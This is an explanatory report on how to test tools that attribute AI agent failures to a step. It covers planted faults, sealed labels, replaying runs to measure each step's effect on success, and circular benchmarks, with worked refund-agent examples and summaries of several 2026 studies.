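| Initial state | A 300-dollar order, a complaint and a photograph of the damage. The policy store holds a current page with a 100-dollar limit and an outdated page with a 250-dollar limit. The agent's memory file gives no limit, and the payment tool enforces none. The file also records the model version, the system prompt and the maximum number of steps. |
| Planted fault | After an exact replay of steps 1 and 2, the search at step 3 returns the outdated page. The agent continues by itself from step 4. |
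| Outcome check | A program reads the payment ledger. A refund of more than 100 dollars without a manager's approval is a failure. |
| Expected evidence | The outdated page in the result of step 3, the 250-dollar limit in the plan at step 6, the offer at step 7 and the payment at step 8. No tool returns an error. |
| Label | Step 3. The faulty input is the outdated policy page. "Cause" means the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, with the agent continuing by itself. |
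| Accepted alternative answers | "The search returned an old page" and "the 250-dollar limit was out of date when the agent looked it up". |
| Wrong answers | Step 6, 7 or 8 as the cause, a limit invented by the model, or "cannot be determined". |
| Location of the sealed label | A separate store that the tool cannot read, together with the planting script. |

The accepted alternatives all lead the engineer to the same repair. "The refund agent" is not accepted, because the run has only one agent and any tool could name it without reading the trace. Step 6 is a wrong answer here because the page has no date, so the agent could not have noticed the problem. If the page had an old date, the tester would have to decide whether to accept step 6 too. The tester, ideally someone who did not build the tool, must decide this before any tool runs. Otherwise, the tester could add the tool's mistakes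 to the list of accepted answers.

The label has to be stored separately from the trace. Benchmark files often keep the two together. In the Hugging Face listing *whowhen pro*, for example, each record has a field for the trace and another for the ground truth, so a tool that receives the whole record can read the answer. For the same reason, the tool must not have access to the planting script, and the case number should be random.

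A tester can also publish a cryptographic hash of the label file before the test. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, so outsiders can check later that the label stayed the same. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise anyone could compute the hash for each of the nine possible steps and see which one matches.

Sealing works less well for rebuilt incidents because news coverage of the originals may be in a model's training data. Wang, Alam and colleagues showed three models the opening of each replication, and the models named the right incident for only 12 of the 108. This is reassuring, but a model could recognise an incident's pattern without being able to name the incident.

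### What else the test set needs

The set needs clean controls, which are cases with no fault, to expose tools that flag too much. For example, ROGUE-AI's automated quality reviews and checks rejected all 8 builds that had a serious flaw, but also 11 of the 18 sound builds. Testing only the flawed builds would not have revealed those false rejections. *Who&When Pro* consists of failed runs, whereas ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions that *CatchBench* describes, allows "no error" as the right answer.

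A clean control should also closely resemble the failures. ROGUE-AI's matched controls keep whatever makes the harmful action attractive and remove only the hazard. In a test built on the refund run, a tester would learn little about false alarms from a control that asks an easy question about opening hours.

The set also needs faults that the agent repaired. The *Who&When Pro* procedure discards runs that succeed despite the inserted error, but a tester could keep them. Suppose the outdated page has an old date, and the agent notices it at step 6, searches again and pays 100 dollars. The tool should report that step 3 contained a fault, that the agent repaired it and that the run succeeded. A tool that treats every irregularity as a failure would wrongly report that the run failed.

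A test case can also include a fault that the agent corrects, followed by one that it misses. If the agent opens the wrong order at step 2, corrects itself and then receives the outdated page, the label is still step 3. A tool that always selects the first mistake would incorrectly choose step 2.

In other cases, the evidence should be missing, so that the right answer is to abstain. Such cases also occur naturally. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 50 unsuccessful runs on web tasks, and in 4 of them the trace was insufficient to attribute the failure. To build such a case from the refund run, a tester could remove the policy page's text from the trace. The tester must also remove the page's content everywhere else it appears, such as in a quotation in the plan, and must not leave an obvious gap that gives the answer away.

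The tester then has to show that the cause can't be determined from the trace. One way is to build a second run in which the policy page gives no limit and the model invents the 250 dollars. If the two traces are identical once the page's text is removed, no tool can determine from the trace which cause produced the wrong limit, and "cannot be determined" is the right label for both. A tool should still get credit for reporting that the wrong limit was in the plan by step 6 and that its source is unknown.

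Finally, the test set needs natural failures, even though their labels are less certain. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) analyses a test that scores a tool on the step where it first raises an alarm, using 108 planted and 55 natural failures. Two trained classifiers were about 46 percentage points more accurate on the planted failures than on the natural ones, so a tester who used only planted failures would have badly overestimated how well both classifiers work on natural ones.

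The mix of planted and natural failures even affected which method ranked first. Probe, one of the classifiers, scored 62.0% overall, and the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 60.7%. Probe leads only when planted failures make up more than 63.0% of the test, and they made up 66.3%. Nine more natural failures would have reversed the order if both methods had kept the same accuracy on each kind. Since no single mix is right for every company, testers should report the results for each kind of case separately.

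## How can one check that the named cause made the run fail?

A tester who plants a fault has already seen the run succeed without it. When a failure occurs naturally, someone has identified its cause only by reading the finished trace. An investigator can test that conclusion by returning to the suspected step, changing it and letting the agent continue.

### What a finished trace leaves out

A single failed trace doesn't show whether the agent behaves the same way in runs that succeed. Suppose somebody reads the refund trace, notices that the agent looked up the payment method and asked for a photograph before it wrote a plan, and labels the cause "disorganised planning". The label is plausible because the disorder came before the failure, but the agent may work in the same order on refunds that turn out right.

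Published labels have the same problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite MAST, a list of 14 kinds of failure drawn from 150 traces. MAST reports that verification failures are also frequent in successful runs. They also cite AgentLocate, which defines the cause by what would happen after a correction, but has a language model predict this from the log instead of making the correction.

An investigator can test whether a suspected step caused the failure by re-running the agent from just before that step, several times with the step changed and several times with nothing changed. If both sets of runs succeed about equally often, the step probably made little difference, however bad it looks in the trace.

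### The chance of success at each step

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, apply this idea to a whole run. Their measure, the prefix value V(h_t), is the agent's chance of success when it resumes from the history h_t, meaning the task and everything the agent did and saw up to step t:

V(h_t) = Pr(success | h_t, B − t steps left)

Here B is the maximum number of steps. The drop at step t is

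Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t)

V(h_0), the value before the agent has done anything, is the agent's ordinary pass rate on the task. V is 0 at the end of a failed run, so the drops add up to the pass rate, and dividing a step's drop by the pass rate gives that step's share of the loss. A negative drop means the step improved the agent's chances.

For the refund run, suppose an investigator copies the agent into a test shop with a fake payment tool and continues it 20 times from each point. A run succeeds if the agent pays 100 dollars. Suppose also that the search returns the current or the outdated page depending on how the agent words its query. The results, which are invented, might look like this:

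| Point in the run | Successes in 20 continuations | V(h_t) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 | 0.80 | – |
| After step 1 and after step 2 | 16 each | 0.80 | 0 |
| After step 3 (outdated page) | 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| After step 4 and after step 5 | 4 each | 0.20 | 0 |
| After step 6 (limit copied into the plan) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| After step 7 (customer accepts the offer) | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| After step 8 and after step 9 | 0 each | 0 | 0 |

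After step 3, the agent still succeeds in 4 of 20 continuations because it sometimes checks the limit again before it makes an offer. Step 3 accounts for 75% of the loss (0.60 of 0.80), step 6 for 19% and step 7 for 6%.

These estimates are rough. Four successes in 20 are consistent with a true rate of about 8% to 42%, and one success in 20 with a rate of 1% to 24%. The drop at step 6 could therefore be due to chance, but the drop at step 3 is too large for that.

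Shen and colleagues also define a point of no return, the earliest step from which V stays below 15% with 95% confidence. In the refund run this is step 7. None of the 20 continuations after that step succeeded, which puts the upper limit for V at 12%. One continuation after step 6 succeeded, so V could still be 20% there.

Who&When defines the decisive step by supposing a correct action at the suspected step, but V is measured by letting the same agent decide again, with its usual mix of good and bad decisions. If the shop's search always returned the outdated page, V would be low from the start and would hardly drop at step 3, even though that page is what the shop has to replace. To see that the page mattered, the investigator would have to substitute the current page and continue the run from there.

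### Judges' labels compared with measured drops

Shen and colleagues took 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that check whether a repair works. Their main agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The agent attempted each task eight times. Tasks that it always or never solved reveal little about where a run went wrong, so the researchers used only the failed runs from the 21 tasks that it solved two to six times.

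To restore a run, they started a fresh copy of the software environment and repeated the recorded commands. After each command they compared the output and the changed files with the recording, ignoring differences such as timestamps, and they dropped the run at the first mismatch. They could restore 70 of 94 runs this way. Most of the other 24 printed values that differ every time, such as random tokens. That left 47 failed runs.

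For each run, they continued the agent eight times from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. They then narrowed down where the largest drops occurred and continued the agent up to 32 times from either side of each drop. Each curve took an average of 331 continuations, about 55 of which served only to test the steps that judges had named.

The judges were four OpenAI models: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3. Each read every trace and either named the step with the earliest mistake or answered "no mistake". Of their 188 answers, 162 named a step. For 107 of those 162 answers (66%), the agent's measured chance of success did not drop at the named step. It dropped by 0.2 or more for only 9. Seven of the 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. Shen and colleagues call this the decisive step, but it need not be the decisive step in Who&When's sense.

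In one run, the agent was fixing a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from the end of step 5, but in none of 32 from the end of step 6. Step 6 was a harmless file search, but the agent's reasoning shows that it had just settled on the wrong part of the code. Three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated this wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth, o3, chose step 49, a test run that passed.

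In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. Judges disproportionately chose edits, where a wrong idea becomes visible.

The 66% figure probably makes the labels look somewhat worse than they are. Of the 162 labels, 43 came after the point of no return, when the chance of success was already close to zero. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and a small drop at the labelled step could easily go unnoticed with 16 continuations on either side. The labels are also not independent, because GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra nearly always chose the same step.

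The score of seven out of 188 is also measured against a step that the method itself often misidentifies. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop in only 28% of the simulations and came within three steps in 47%. The point of no return is more reliable because it depends on a confidence limit, not on which of several similar drops happens to be largest.

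Some of the mismatch comes from the judges' prompt, which defined an error as a thought or action of the agent, never a result from the environment. A judge following that rule could not blame the outdated page in the refund run, but V drops as soon as the page arrives.

The labels contain some information, but they are a weak basis for deciding where to make a repair. The steps that the two GPT-6 models chose, together with the steps next to them, accounted for 16% of the total loss, compared with 4% around a random step.

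Shen and colleagues also tested whether the curves are useful in practice. They estimate that abandoning a failing run at a point chosen from its curve and starting afresh would raise the success rate on tasks like these from 44% to 57%, assuming that this rule never interrupts a run that was going to succeed. They estimate that restarting at a judge's label would lower the rate by 3 to 8 percentage points, partly because the judges would interrupt some runs that were going to succeed. In 240 real restarts at points chosen from the curves, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, less than the predicted 45% but more than the 26% expected from continuing.

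### Mistakes reported in successful runs

The researchers mixed ten successful runs in with the failures without telling the judges. The prompt defined an error as something that contributes to a wrong outcome, so the right answer for all ten was "no mistake". GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported an error in 8 of the 10, GPT-5.5 in 4 and o3 in 3. With only ten runs, a result of 8 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. But both GPT-6 models also reported an error in all ten successful runs of a second agent.

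GPT-5.5 and o3 had the opposite weakness, answering "no mistake" on 11 and 13 of the 47 failed runs, respectively, while each GPT-6 model did so once. A test on only the failed runs would have made the GPT-6 models look more thorough.

A human annotator with a software-engineering background labelled 30 of the failed runs and the same ten successful ones without knowing which had failed. The annotator reported an error in only one successful run and answered "no mistake" on 7 of the failed ones. On the other 23 failed runs, the annotator placed 2 labels at the largest drop and 10 after the point of no return. Shen and colleagues had measured the drop at 10 of the 23 labelled steps and found no drop at 5 of those 10.

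Claude Opus 5.5 followed the same procedure as the annotator and reported no errors in the successful runs, but only one of its 19 labels fell at the largest drop. Both results suggest that a careful reader can avoid false alarms and still miss the point where the agent lost its chance of success. There was only one human annotator, so it is unclear how far another engineer would have agreed.

### Where the study is weak

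The 47 curves come from only 18 tasks, so a few unusual bugs could have strongly affected the results. Shen and colleagues repeated the study with 60 failed runs of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. The chance of success did not drop at 63% of the labels, and 14 of 240 answers named the step with the largest drop. These results are reassuring, but both models belong to the same family and ran with the same agent software on the same tasks.

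The smaller model also ran out of steps in 58% of its continuations. V counts those as failures, so a late drop may mean only that the agent had too few steps left. The researchers checked this on ten runs of the main agent by giving every continuation the full number of steps. In four of those runs, the largest drop moved later.

Finally, V measures a cause relative to the agent's own average behaviour. A stronger agent that took over halfway might recover easily, and its curve for the same trace would look quite different. The method also cannot explain an agent's most consistent failures, which are arguably the ones an operator would most like to understand. The study excluded 36 of the 150 tasks because the main agent succeeded at most once in eight attempts, which puts V near zero from the start.

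### Does the restored run behave like the original?

A restored state can appear identical to the saved one and still lead to a different run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this in a simple test environment where tools fail at random. They used a fixed script instead of a language model, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states and restored each five times. Digital fingerprints of the saved data matched exactly.

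The five restored copies behaved identically to one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

The environment draws its random numbers from a sequence that the computer generates from a starting value. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a state, the live run had already used part of this sequence, but the saved data did not record how much. Each of the five restored copies therefore started the sequence from the beginning, so they all drew the same random numbers, which differed from the ones the live run drew after the save. Once the saved state included the position in the sequence, every restored run matched the live one.

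An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have concluded that the restoration was perfect. Comparing final results would not have revealed the problem either, because the script retried failed tools until they worked, so the result was always the same. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what a real language model does. A model that sees an unexpected tool error could well act differently, but the size of that effect is unknown.

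One proposal is that anyone who explains a failure by re-running an agent should publish a replay certificate, which gives the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run. The reference is either the live run or a run rebuilt by repeating all the recorded steps. The investigator fixes the required rate in advance, changes nothing in the restored run during the check, and counts the states that could not be restored. The certificate should also include evidence that the comparison would detect a real difference.

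How closely restored runs must agree with the original or reference runs depends on the claim. The claim "This exact run would have succeeded with the current policy page" requires a restored run that matches the original step by step, including its random events. The claim "The current policy page raises the success rate from 20% to 80%" only requires restored runs to succeed as often as the reference runs, within a margin fixed beforehand.

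Shen and colleagues did part of this. They checked every restored state against the recording and reported how many runs failed the check. For five runs, they also compared continuations from the very start with the agent's ordinary runs and found no significant difference. But with eight runs on each side, even a difference between zero successes and four would not have been significant, so the test could detect only large errors.

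### What DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay execute

DoVer, by Ma and colleagues, divides a failed run into separate attempts at the task, and a language model names a suspected error in each. To test a suspicion, DoVer rewrites the plan, or an instruction from the orchestrator to another agent, and continues the run from that point three times. The suspicion counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents carried out the change in at least two runs but still made little or no progress.

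Of 171 suspected causes of failure in runs on Who&When tasks, DoVer validated 27, partly validated 8, refuted 31 and left 105 inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. In one run, DoVer instructed the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, which it had no tool to do. Ma and colleagues had to collect new failures for their experiments because the published Who&When logs contain only messages, which are not enough to restart a run. A company that wants to test causes later has to save whatever a restart requires in addition to the messages.

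DoVer compares the edited runs with the original failure, not with unedited runs from the same point, so a useless edit can look like a repair. In the refund example, the agent succeeds 80% of the time from the state before step 2 without any edit. An edit with no effect would therefore still produce at least two successes in three runs about 90% of the time. The problem is probably smaller on the harder web tasks, where only 18% of the edited runs succeeded, and could matter more on a set of mathematics problems, where 49% did.

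*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a suspected step. It replays the run with a repair message specific to that diagnosis, and if the outcome changes, it uses the change as evidence to revise the attribution. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the experiments included placebo messages and corrections at the wrong step. DoVer lacks these controls. However, the main replays and the controls used different temperatures (a setting for how randomly a model chooses its words), so the correction may not explain the whole difference between their results.

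A correction can also rescue a run when it is given at a step that didn't cause the failure. If a message at step 6 tells the refund agent that the limit is 100 dollars, the agent will probably pay the right amount. The same message would probably work at step 4 or 5, where nothing went wrong. A successful run after a correction therefore shows that the correction was enough to rescue it, but not that the step where it was given caused the failure.

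The basic operation in *Causal Agent Replay* is to have the same model make a decision again, though it can also force an action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model. Everything after the repeated decision also happens again, so a run can succeed on replay even if that decision didn't cause the failure. In the refund example, repeating step 1, where the agent harmlessly reads the complaint, would rescue 80% of the runs because the agent also gets another chance at the search.

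The method therefore selects the last step where a new decision still has a clear effect. In the invented numbers, this is step 6, where a new decision makes 20% of the runs succeed. At step 7 only 5% succeed, which is too close to zero to be a clear effect in a sample of 20 runs. Another reasonable rule is to select the step with the largest drop in the success rate, which is step 3, so an incident report has to state the rule behind its conclusion.

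The method's accuracy on real failures is unknown, because its published validation used small artificial models with a known cause and its demonstrations used simulated tools. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *CausalFlow* re-runs the later steps only where it can and predicts them otherwise. Those predictions again rely on the untested judgement that re-running was supposed to replace.

None of the four methods reports a replay certificate, so a reader cannot tell how often a restored run would have diverged from the original run without any edit.

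An edit can also make the agent's history disagree with the world. Suppose the customer has already accepted 250 dollars, and the investigator changes the plan in the agent's history to 100 dollars. The agent now has a correct plan and a customer who was promised 250 dollars, which would never have happened without the edit. To test the plan fairly, the investigator has to restart the run from a point before the offer.

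### When a hosted model cannot repeat a run exactly

Many companies rent their model from a provider and cannot make it reproduce an earlier answer. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a hosted model, and none of the four comparable pairs of answers matched. A model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 calls. Four pairs is a very small sample, but such differences have a known technical cause. *Causal Agent Replay* explains that tiny rounding differences depend on how many requests the provider processes together and can change the output even at temperature 0.

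When exact replay is impossible, the investigator should compare success rates. The steps before the suspected one stay fixed, because the trace already contains the model's outputs and the tools' results. From the restored state, the investigator runs the agent many times with the change and many times without it. It is sensible to alternate between the two, so that an update by the provider halfway through affects both equally.

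The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. At the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 80% takes about 10 runs of each kind, and detecting a rise from 20% to 50% takes about 40. DoVer's three runs would detect only very large effects.

Switching to a local open-weight model would allow exact replay, but it would test a different agent, which might not have relied on the outdated page. Sometimes the company cannot restore the state because the provider has retired the model or nobody saved the files. The incident report should then describe the named cause as an untested hypothesis, even if everyone who reads the trace agrees on it.

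## When does a benchmark only test a tool against its own rules?

A benchmark is circular when its cases, or the labels that define the right answers, depend on the rules, assumptions or outputs of the tool it tests. A tester learns little about the tool from such a benchmark, even after planting a fault and re-running the agent to confirm that the fault caused the failure.

### One tool, two sets of cases

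Suppose a company builds a tool with rules for five families of fault: tool errors, loops, malformed tool calls, broken instructions and tasks abandoned early. The company plants 200 faults from these families, and the tool names the right cause in 190 cases, or 95%. An outside group then collects another 200 failures without looking at the rules, and only 80 of them belong to the five families. The results on this second set, which are invented, look like this:

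| Failures in the second set | Cases | Right | Confidently wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the five families | 80 | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Outside them | 120 | 12 | 84 | 24 |
| All | 200 | 88 | 88 | 24 |

Accuracy is now 44%. The confident-wrong rate, the share of cases in which the tool reports a wrong cause with high confidence, is also 44%. When the tool names a cause, it is right half the time.

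The tool itself did not get worse. On its own five families it is right 95% of the time in both tests. Overall accuracy is a weighted average,

A = p × a_in + (1 − p) × a_out

where p is the share of cases that belong to the tool's families, and a_in and a_out are its accuracy inside and outside them. In the second test this gives 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44. In the company's own test p is 1, so a_out has no effect on the result.

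A larger test of the same kind would not reveal the problem. With 190 right answers out of 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%. Adding 2,000 cases from the same families would only narrow the interval around the same figure.

A tool can give a confident but wrong answer when a failure falls outside the families it covers. In the refund run, the cause is an outdated policy page, which none of the five rules covers. But at step 8 the agent pays more than 100 dollars without a manager's approval, which matches the rule for broken instructions, so the tool identifies step 8 as the cause.

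### Labels that come from the tool

A benchmark is most directly circular when the tool's own rules produce the labels. The tool then agrees with every label, however often it is wrong about the real cause. Copying only some of the labels also inflates accuracy. If a random share s of the labels comes from the tool and the rest are independent, a tool with true accuracy a will score s + (1 − s) × a. Copying half the labels would raise the score of the tool above from 44% to 72%.

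Medical researchers call this incorporation bias. It occurs when the test under study is part of the reference diagnosis used to judge it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it inflates both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the test detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of researchers testing whether a hand X-ray predicts which broken fingers will need surgery. They take the surgeons' decisions as the truth, but the surgeons looked at the X-rays when they decided. The same review found this bias in all three police studies it examined, where a field sobriety test served as both the test and the reference for whether a driver was impaired.

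The bias can also favour the comparison test over the test under study. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the older test used for comparison was part of the reference diagnosis. A benchmark for agent tools would have the same flaw if its builders used an existing tool to draft the labels and then compared a new tool with that existing tool.

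A benchmark's labels also depend on the tool if annotators see the tool's answer before giving their own. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) cite experiments in which people who saw a language model's answer first tended to adopt it, even when it was demonstrably wrong. They suggest deliberately showing annotators some wrong labels to see whether anyone objects.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* is about search engines, whose developers increasingly use language models to judge whether a document is relevant to a query. Its first entry, "Circularity", is defined as "leaking the evaluation signal into the IR [information retrieval] system". This can happen even if the developers and evaluators work separately, because they may share training data or rules of thumb. To measure the effect, Dietz and colleagues recommend ranking the competing systems by the model's labels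 and again by human labels, then checking how far the two rankings differ.

Dietz and colleagues demonstrate this on 60 systems from a 2024 competition. Human assessors and UMBRELA, a language-model evaluator, had both graded the documents. The two sets of grades disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of pairs. Dietz and colleagues then re-sorted every system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored them again, and the disagreement rose to 18% of pairs. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's grades but 0.68 to 0.72 by the human grades.

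The re-sorting also improved the results as judged by the human assessors, so part of the gain was real. The demonstration is also an extreme case, because it used the same grades to sort and score the results. But one of the original systems, with a built-in language-model evaluator, already scored 0.81 by UMBRELA's grades, compared with 0.63 by the human grades.

### Faults from the tool's own list

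A benchmark with correct labels is still circular if its faults come from the same list that the developers wrote the tool's rules to cover. The measured accuracy is then right for those faults, but it overstates how many kinds of failure the tool can handle. The company's test in the example had this problem.

In *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents*, Kuvshinova and Jin (2026) looked for such links in a test of their own tool. The tool diagnoses outages in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. It gives a language model a graph of the services, alerts, configuration files and other objects involved in an incident, and the model searches the graph for the cause.

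In some of the test incidents, a program called ChaosMesh injected the fault. The labelled cause in those incidents is the ChaosMesh object, which also appears in the graph the model reads. Kuvshinova and Jin's tool solved all five such incidents in one comparison, but it only had to pick out an object whose purpose is to cause faults. They call this result "benchmark-coupled" because a real outage contains no such object.

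Kuvshinova and Jin then tried the tool on 12 ChaosMesh incidents, with the injector hidden and the first affected service as the right answer. The tool found that service in 8 of them. This task is more realistic, but they made the new labels themselves, modified part of the tool for this test and ran each incident once. They present the result as exploratory.

Another check removed the prompt's hints about particular kinds of fault. On 19 incidents, the tool's score for naming the faulty object fell from 0.95 to 0.70, close to the 0.68 scored by an earlier version. Nearly all the apparent improvement over that version therefore depended on the hints. Even the run without hints was not entirely clean, because the program code still contained details specific to ChaosMesh. Kuvshinova and Jin use the term "fault-injector coupling" for the mistake of treating success that depends on such details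 as a general ability to diagnose injected faults.

When the language model reaches no verdict, the tool can fall back on a fixed rule that names one of the visited objects as the root cause. In a benchmark whose faults tend to sit in similar places, such a rule can often be right by luck, and its correct guesses are then counted as the model's diagnoses. In the 200-case example, a fallback rule would turn the 24 abstentions into guesses. Kuvshinova and Jin wrote a check that counts the fallback answers and accepts a gain only if their share is below a preset limit. They had not produced the check's report for the published runs, so it is unknown how much of the 0.95 came from fallback answers.

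### Rules tuned on the test cases

Developers who adjust a rule until it works on the test cases will also fit it to chance features of those cases. This inflates the measured accuracy even within the families that the tool covers. Medical researchers do the equivalent when they choose the cut-off for a positive result after seeing the data, as happened in 16 of the 18 studies in *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis*.

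The usual remedy is to write the rules using one set of cases and test them on another. Gopal and Krishnan (2026) did this in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, using failures of online services from the OpenRCA benchmark. One OpenRCA dataset covers two deployments of the same kind of web shop. A language model received the right answer for each of 70 failures in the first deployment and reconstructed the evidence that led to it. A further procedure turned these reconstructions into 158 rules.

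Gopal and Krishnan then gave the rules to an agent that had to diagnose 78 failures in the second deployment. The agent solved 11 without rules, 28 with the mined rules, 19 with rules a person had written with help from a coding assistant, and 15 with control rules, which the same language model wrote from only the names of the faults and of the available measurements. After correction for multiple comparisons, the mined rules' only statistically significant gain in solved failures was over having no rules. They also clearly beat the control on a secondary score that gives credit for partly correct answers, which the researchers chose after seeing the main result. Their lead over the handwritten rules was not significant on either score.

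The two sets contain different failures, but both deployments have the same layout and the same 15 types of fault. The mined rules cover all 15, so the experiment did not test them on a new type of fault. For the three fault types whose rules were based on only one or two failures, the agent named the right type in 1 of 8 instances, both with and without the rules. For the other twelve, it named the right type in 14 of 56 instances without the rules and 32 with them. Eight instances are very few, but they give no reason to expect the rules to help much with a fault type they have never covered.

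The handwritten rules were more closely tied to their test, because on three sets of failures they were scored partly on the same failures used to write them. When Gopal and Krishnan removed those failures, the improvement was statistically significant on only one of the three sets. The other two improvements had not been significant on the main score before the removal either, so the comparison does not show how much the overlap had inflated them.

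### One model in every role

The same language model can generate the failures, label their causes, run inside the tool and grade the tool's answers. It has the same blind spots in each role, even if the people involved have never seen one another's work. If it tends to pick the step where damage becomes visible as the cause, the labels and the tool will both wrongly name the payment in the refund run, and the test will score the tool's answer as correct.

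The effect of wrong labels depends on whether a tool makes the same errors. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons of two medical tests against an imperfect reference. The estimated difference in accuracy was often only slightly off, and was badly off only when one test tended to make the same errors as the reference and the other did not. A benchmark with some wrong labels can therefore still compare two tools fairly, unless the labels share one tool's mistakes, as they would if they came from the model inside that tool.

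Shared labels can also lower the score of a better tool. Dietz and colleagues quote the computer scientist Ian Soboroff, who argues that when a model writes the answers counted as true, no tool can score higher than that model. A tool that correctly named the policy page as the cause would lose a point each time the labelling model had named the payment.

Using several models helps somewhat. Dietz and colleagues recommend a majority vote that leaves out any model related to the system under test, though they warn that models from different developers still learn from overlapping data. Human checks are stronger evidence. In Gopal and Krishnan's study, GPT-5.2 made the diagnoses, analysed its own failures and wrote the rules. Two engineers from the same organisation, who had not written the paper, checked 30 of the model's judgements about whether the evidence had pointed to the right answer.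 They agreed with the model about as well as with each other. But they had seen the right answers, so the check does not show that the evidence alone would have led anyone to the cause. The count of 28 solved failures is less affected by GPT-5.2 judging its own work, because it comes from the benchmark's labels.

### Who scores the unclear answers?

Some answers are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. If a tool attributes the bad refund to "a policy problem around step 3", a generous scorer would accept that answer but a strict one would not. Developers who score their own tool, as the builders of the cloud decoy did, will probably score generously, which inflates accuracy and lowers the measured rate of wrong answers.

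*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), a study of security software, shows how large this effect can be and how blinding can limit it. Security teams use detection rules to search computer logs for signs of an attack, and they add exceptions when a rule causes too many false alarms. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran wrote a program to decide whether a revision narrowed a rule by adding exceptions, and ran it on 8,234 revisions.

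To test the program, the researchers drew 60 revisions that it had classified as narrowing and 60 that it had not. One author labelled all 120 in shuffled order, seeing only what had changed in the rule, without the maintainers' explanations. The possible labels were "suppression" (their word for narrowing), "not a suppression" and "unclear".

The labeller could not decide 27 of the 120, or 22.5%. After late corrections, the program classified 66 of the revisions as narrowing. The labeller confirmed 48 of these, rejected 10 and was unsure about 8. The paper leaves out the unsure ones and reports a precision of 48/58, or 83%. The precision would be 85% if all 8 were correct and 73% if none were. Readers can calculate this range only because the paper reports the undecided cases.

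The paper also estimates that the program finds 91% of all narrowing revisions, but this figure is much less certain. It relies partly on 13 decided revisions from a group of 5,861 in which the program detected no relevant change. The labeller found no missed narrowing among the 13, but the true rate in the group could still be about 20%. At that rate, the program would have missed well over a thousand narrowing revisions and found only about half of the total.

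The blinding did not remove every link between the program and the labels used to test it. The only labeller was an author, who discussed 15 of the revisions with an AI assistant. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran also corrected the program after drawing the sample, and they illustrate one correction with a revision from it, so the final version was not tested on an entirely new sample. The maintainers' explanations are a more independent check because neither the program nor the labeller had used them. Phrases such as "false positive" appear in 31% of the explanations that could be matched to a narrowing revision, compared with 3% for revisions that, by the program's definition, neither added nor withdrew exceptions.

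### How AgentTrace was built and tested

*AGENTTRACE* (Wang, 2026) reports that its tool, AgentTrace (not AgentTracer or AgenTracer), ranks the true cause first in 94.9% of 550 failures. The tool builds a graph of which steps influenced which, follows it backwards from the error, and ranks the steps it reaches. It does not need a language model.

Wang generated the failures from templates for ten kinds of work, such as customer service and software development. The procedure writes a correct run of 8 to 15 steps, inserts a bug at one step and writes its consequences into the later steps. It places 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3, 30% at steps 4 to 6 and 10% at step 7 or later. The labels have a sound basis because Wang verified that removing the bug prevents the error.

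The ranking uses 17 features in five groups, and the group that describes a step's position has a weight of 0.70 out of 1. Wang chose the weights by trying many combinations on 50 scenarios that are not among the 550 test cases and keeping the combination that most often ranked the bug first. But the paper describes only one way of generating scenarios, so the bugs in those 50 are presumably in similar places to the bugs in the test cases.

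AgentTrace is right in 87.3% of cases with the position features alone, and in 45.6% with only the features for graph structure and text content. The published figures do not support the idea that it has simply learned that bugs come early. A tool that always named the same step number would be right at most 60% of the time, because steps 2 and 3 together contain 60% of the bugs. AgentTrace was right for 92.7% of the bugs at step 7 or later.

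The published formula does not explain the success either. Two of the four position features are a step's distance from the start and from the end of the run. After scaling, the two distances add up to the same number for every step, so they cannot affect the ranking. The other two features are the step's depth in the graph and its distance from the error, and the paper does not explain why those should identify the bug so often.

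Wang argues that position also matters outside the benchmark, because early planning decisions shape everything that follows in many real systems. This is plausible, but AgentTrace has not yet been tested on traces from real use, which Wang leaves to future work. Wang also attributes 8 of the tool's 28 failures to bugs at unusual positions, mostly late ones, where the tool favoured earlier steps. A blind version of the benchmark hides explicit markers of the bugs but leaves the bugs in the same positions.

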